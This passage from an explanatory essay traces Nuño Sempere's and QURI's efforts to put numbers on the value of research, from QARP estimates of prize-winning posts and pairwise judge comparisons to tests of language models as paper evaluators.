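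The result about Guesstimate was the most likely to affect his plans. If the program really was far more important than anything else he had done, he would probably put much more effort into software. He had recently concentrated on writing and mentoring, and was considering going back to software.

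## What QURI did with the idea from 2021 on

Sempere went on using the unit to choose his own projects. He listed possible projects, guessed the value of each in QARPs, and carried out the most promising ones. Each guess took him anywhere from a moment to five minutes. He estimated the hours each project would need too, though he said he wasn't very good at that. He also called the unit a "microbostrom", presumably after the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote two of the works on the scale.

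He kept the list in a spreadsheet, later moved it to Foretold, and offered to set up the same system for other researchers. He claimed only that the system wasn't recommending terrible projects, and pointed to several posts it had led to, which readers had received fairly well. Their reception is some evidence for this, but nobody knows what he would have chosen without the system.

### The prize winners

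In 2021, as part of QURI's efforts to estimate the impact of projects, Sempere applied the unit to other people's work, starting with the first ten posts to win the EA Forum Prize, from 2017 and 2018. He replaced the rubric with a few lines of reasoning about each post and sometimes a small Guesstimate model. He gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value four times out of five, instead of single numbers. When a post reported on a project, he rated the two separately.

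| Item | Sempere's 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Grants made by the winner of a 2017 donor lottery | 500 mQ to 4 Q |
| The winner's report on those grants | 50 to 250 mQ |
| A review of AI alignment research and charities | 40 to 800 mQ |
| A study of whether companies keep animal welfare promises | 0 to 100 mQ |
| A critique of the climate charity Cool Earth | −5 to 20 mQ |
| A hiring round at the Effective Altruism Foundation | −70 to −5 mQ |
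| The foundation's post on what it learned from hiring | 0 to 30 mQ |

Gooen had complained that nothing in the first experiment scored below zero, and this time the hiring round did. The foundation made two job offers, but one candidate declined and the other left within months. The applicants had also spent time they could have used for something else. Sempere estimated the loss at half a month to five months of full-time work and converted it into mQ. His summary table has −70 to 5, apparently because he dropped the minus sign before the 5. The post about the round scored higher because other organisations used its advice.

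He also had to divide the credit for joint work, because several people can each claim all of a project's counterfactual value. If a donor and a researcher are both indispensable to a study worth 100 mQ, each has a counterfactual value of 100 mQ, and together they seem to have produced 200. Shapley values avoid this double counting. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In this example, the donor and the researcher get 50 mQ each. Sempere's *Estimating value*, a collection of his posts on the subject, opens with two about Shapley values.

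For the prize winners, he used a shortcut, dividing the counterfactual value by the number of people the project needed. This works when nothing happens unless everyone takes part. But suppose a donor can achieve 60 alone and 100 with an adviser, who achieves nothing alone. The adviser adds 0 by joining first and 40 by joining second, so the adviser's Shapley value is the average, 20. The donor adds 60 by joining first and 100 by joining second, so the donor's is 80. The shortcut gives the adviser the correct 20 but the donor only 50, so their shares total 70 instead of 100.

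A commenter found a related problem with the donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where the money goes. About 30 people had entered that year's two lotteries, so dividing the value among all of them would have left the winner with 3% to 10%. Sempere had given the winner 30% to 50%. He conceded that his description of the method was wrong for this case, because he had treated all the potential winners as one contributor and then given the actual winner much of their share.

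Sempere's estimate for the AI alignment review relied heavily on guesses. The review, written under the name Larks, compared charities to help donors choose between them. Sempere guessed that it had influenced $100,000 to $1 million in donations, and he split the credit equally between Larks, the donors and the charities. To convert dollars into mQ, he looked at an organisation that had spent $3 million to produce about 12 papers. He valued each paper at 50 to 250 mQ and assumed that the organisation's other benefits were worth 2 to 20 times as much as its papers. The result implied that a month of one person's work in AI safety produced 2 to 15 mQ. Elsewhere he had assumed 10 to 50 mQ a month for new staff at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He thought the difference might be real, but he had not set out to find it, and his two assumptions could just as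 well have been inconsistent.

He valued a donation-matching campaign and a conference by the money they moved to charities instead of using the unit. His interval for the conference was $100 to $350,000, which he called "absurdly wide".

The exercise took Sempere 10 to 30 hours. After readers commented, he counted three mistakes. He had overlooked what the foundation learned from its hiring round, underestimated the influence of the Cool Earth critique, and probably underestimated the harm the lottery report could have done by promoting ALLFED. He called this error rate of about 30% "quite brutal" and a lower bound, since readers may have missed other mistakes. They could also correct a missing fact more easily than a value. Sempere normally tested his confidence by making predictions and checking how many came true, but here he could only compare his intuitions with other people's.

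### Six judges and fifteen documents

Sempere made that comparison in March 2022 for *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. Six researchers whose judgement he respected, including Gooen, each spent one to two hours valuing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The reference works came from the old scale. The paper on Goodhart's law, which had been his example of 100 mQ, now had a value of 1. One reader of the prize ratings had argued that this paper belonged a level higher because a version of it had won $5,000 in a prize for AI alignment work.

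The judges compared two documents at a time in a web application, estimating how many times as valuable the first was as the second. A sorting procedure chose the pairs, so a judge needed at most about 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. The procedure also prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, but the ratios could still conflict.

Sempere combined conflicting ratios with a geometric mean. Suppose a judge says directly that B is 25 times as valuable as A, but the judge's other answers imply 20 times by one chain of comparisons and 60 times by another. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three figures, 30,000, which is about 31. An ordinary average would let large ratios dominate. The ordinary average of 100 and 1/100 is about 50, but their geometric mean is 1, because errors by the same factor in opposite directions cancel out.

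The judges ranked the documents in fairly similar orders. Ranking was the easier part, because few people would put a forum comment above Shannon's paper. The ratios were much less consistent, even for a single judge. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons were 2, 100 and 2, which implies that the top document was 400 times as valuable as the bottom one. When asked to compare those two directly, Yagudin said 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, but the ratio for one pair was still 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

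The judges also disagreed about how widely research varies in value. Fin Moorhouse's estimates for the most and least valuable documents differed by 5.1 orders of magnitude, and Leech's differed by 12.6. When a commenter suggested that such projects usually differ far less, Leech replied that the short wiki entry on the list had 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, those factors already come to 11 orders of magnitude. Each factor sounds possible, but halving the exponents gives a range near Moorhouse's, and the exercise had no way to determine which of them was right.

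Some of the disagreement may have come from the question itself, because participants were unsure whether "value" meant counterfactual, Shapley or total value. Linch Zhang, another judge, had little intuition for counterfactual value without deep thought, since it depends on specific events, such as a report leading a funder to make a better decision. The time limit probably made this harder.

Sempere had planned to build a shared unit of research value from the group's combined estimates. Forecasters would then have predicted how the group would value a new project, and funders could have paid accordingly. The inconsistencies made him doubt that the combined estimate was a good best guess, and he decided to improve how he collected and combined judgements before building a forecasting system on them. He suspected funders were just as inconsistent. If so, the ratings could still improve on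 current decisions, but he had not tested any funders.

Jonas Moss later modelled each comparison as a true ratio distorted by random error, which makes it possible to estimate the values by regression and to measure how consistent each judge is. Moss applied the model to the six researchers' answers.

### Nine grants for AI safety

Later in 2022 Sempere tried again with more preparation and a discussion. Six people, four of them from the first test, valued the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Sempere kept some of the judges, the application and the interest in ratios from the earlier work, but not the QARP.

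Each judge was to value the grants by two methods. One used the app, which now accepted ranges. In the other, the judge sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. In many cases, one person's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. A hypothetical example would be "10 to 100" by one method and "500 to 1,000" by the other. Differences in knowledge or values between judges cannot explain this, since both intervals came from the same person.

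The judges then discussed the grants for an hour and divided about 100 points of value among them. Their estimates now mostly overlapped. The largest grant in one judge's ranking went to the Oxford research group GovAI, and the six intervals for it included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlapped, but an interval as wide as the last would overlap with almost any other.

Sempere treated the judges' agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. They may have learned relevant facts from one another, or they may have given in to social pressure. They had also all received a briefing that included some of his opinions. One participant thought the convergence came from common sense and from moving points between grants, not from the pairwise comparisons. Sempere suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently, which would help distinguish shared knowledge from social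 pressure within one group.

Evaluating the grants took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. Sempere guessed that EA funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so evaluating them all this way would take between half and two full-time jobs. That seemed feasible to him, but he now preferred quick relative estimates for minor decisions and explicit models of impact for major ones.

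Sempere sketched such a model for GovAI. It starts with a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the one to build it. The model assumes that GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this five-point improvement gives a 0.16 percentage point reduction in existential risk. He reported 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 0.52.

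The model is imprecise, since it contains a slip and its versions differ sixfold, but a reader can find the slip and see that the result depends heavily on the five-point improvement. A commenter trusted the model even less than most rough calculations because it left out GovAI's main route to impact, building up a field of researchers. To criticise "71 points out of 100" in that way, a reader would first have to ask the judge where the number came from.

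### Ratios in place of a unit

Gooen drew a different lesson and in 2023 proposed relative value functions, computer programs that take any two items and return a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. He gave "a quality-adjusted research paper" as an example of a unit that would not work. He argued that global health papers and AI papers differ so much that a single unit makes the estimates extremely uncertain, while a separate unit for every field needs a long rulebook.

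A common unit can also hide what people know. Suppose someone knows that ten apples are worth exactly ten times as much as one apple, but measures both in pears and thinks one apple is worth between 0.1 and 10 pears. Ten apples are then worth between 1 and 100 pears. The two ranges overlap, so anyone who sees only the ranges might conclude that one apple could be worth more than ten. Both ranges reflect the same uncertainty about the value of an apple in pears, which should cancel out when the two are compared. The two values are correlated, and a list of separate ranges does not record the correlation.

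A relative value function can, for example, draw a random value for an apple and use that same draw to value ten apples, so the ratio is always ten. A few lines of code in Squiggle, QURI's language for estimates, can generate a table of every possible pair, so the writer doesn't have to fill it in. Two people who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war can still agree on ratios within each field, and someone else can connect the fields later.

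A commenter who had read the code of QURI's demonstration objected, in the exchange *I think you might not quite yet grok the main benefits*, that its tables were fully compatible with a single unit. If a table gives the value of every item relative to one reference item, dividing one entry by another produces any other ratio. The objection is correct as long as the program keeps the random draws for different items paired. The gain therefore comes from recording correlations, which a more careful version of the QARP could also have done. Neither format improves a judge's guesses, and writing the functions takes programming skill that most evaluators lack.

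### Evaluation in 2026

Sempere has written that he gave up after realising that "there wasn't much demand for the real version of this", as opposed to pretending to evaluate things. He still finds the research interesting. Gooen's account of raising money is less bitter but also suggests weak demand. In the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that two funders interested in this area, the FTX Future Fund and a forecasting fund at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had both closed fairly quickly. The test results may also help explain the weak demand, since a funder has little reason to pay for ratings that may change by a factor of ten when someone asks the question differently.

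QURI's last new evaluation tool, RoastMyPost, uses language models to check blog posts for false claims, fallacies, bad arithmetic and broken links. It does not try to measure value. Gooen (2025), who introduced it in *Announcing RoastMyPost*, warned that it raised many false alarms and suited people who would review each flag. An early user found that almost none of the flags called for a change. For example, the fact checker had flagged the claim that there are more farmed shrimps than chickens. The tool stayed online when QURI stopped new research in June 2026. QURI had enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance, but it has no full-time employees.

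Others are now testing whether language models can do the judging more cheaply. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research papers, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes the results. Its link to Sempere's work is through David Reinstein, who works on its evaluation metrics and had asked under the 2022 post whether Sempere knew a good way to break down the value of research. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, since overtaken by newer models, the same rubric as the human experts and compared the scores on 45 papers.

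The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Two human experts had a correlation of 0.43 on overall quality. The researchers had compared the model with the average of about two people, which is less noisy than one person's score. After a correction for this, the model's correlation with an individual expert was 0.44. The model did about as well as another expert, but the uncertainty is too large to tell which was better, with a range of 0.13 to 0.66 for the humans alone. The model cost a few dollars per paper.

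The model also scored papers about six points out of 100 higher than people did on average, and it gave very good and very bad papers scores closer to the middle. This narrower range is a serious fault for a funder, because the exceptional projects matter most. Percentile scores, like marks out of ten, can't show how many times more valuable one project is than another. The model's training data may also have included some of the papers or discussions of them.

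*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a smaller test of pairwise comparisons, in which five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A language model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so a model could match the experts on this task without being a very good judge.
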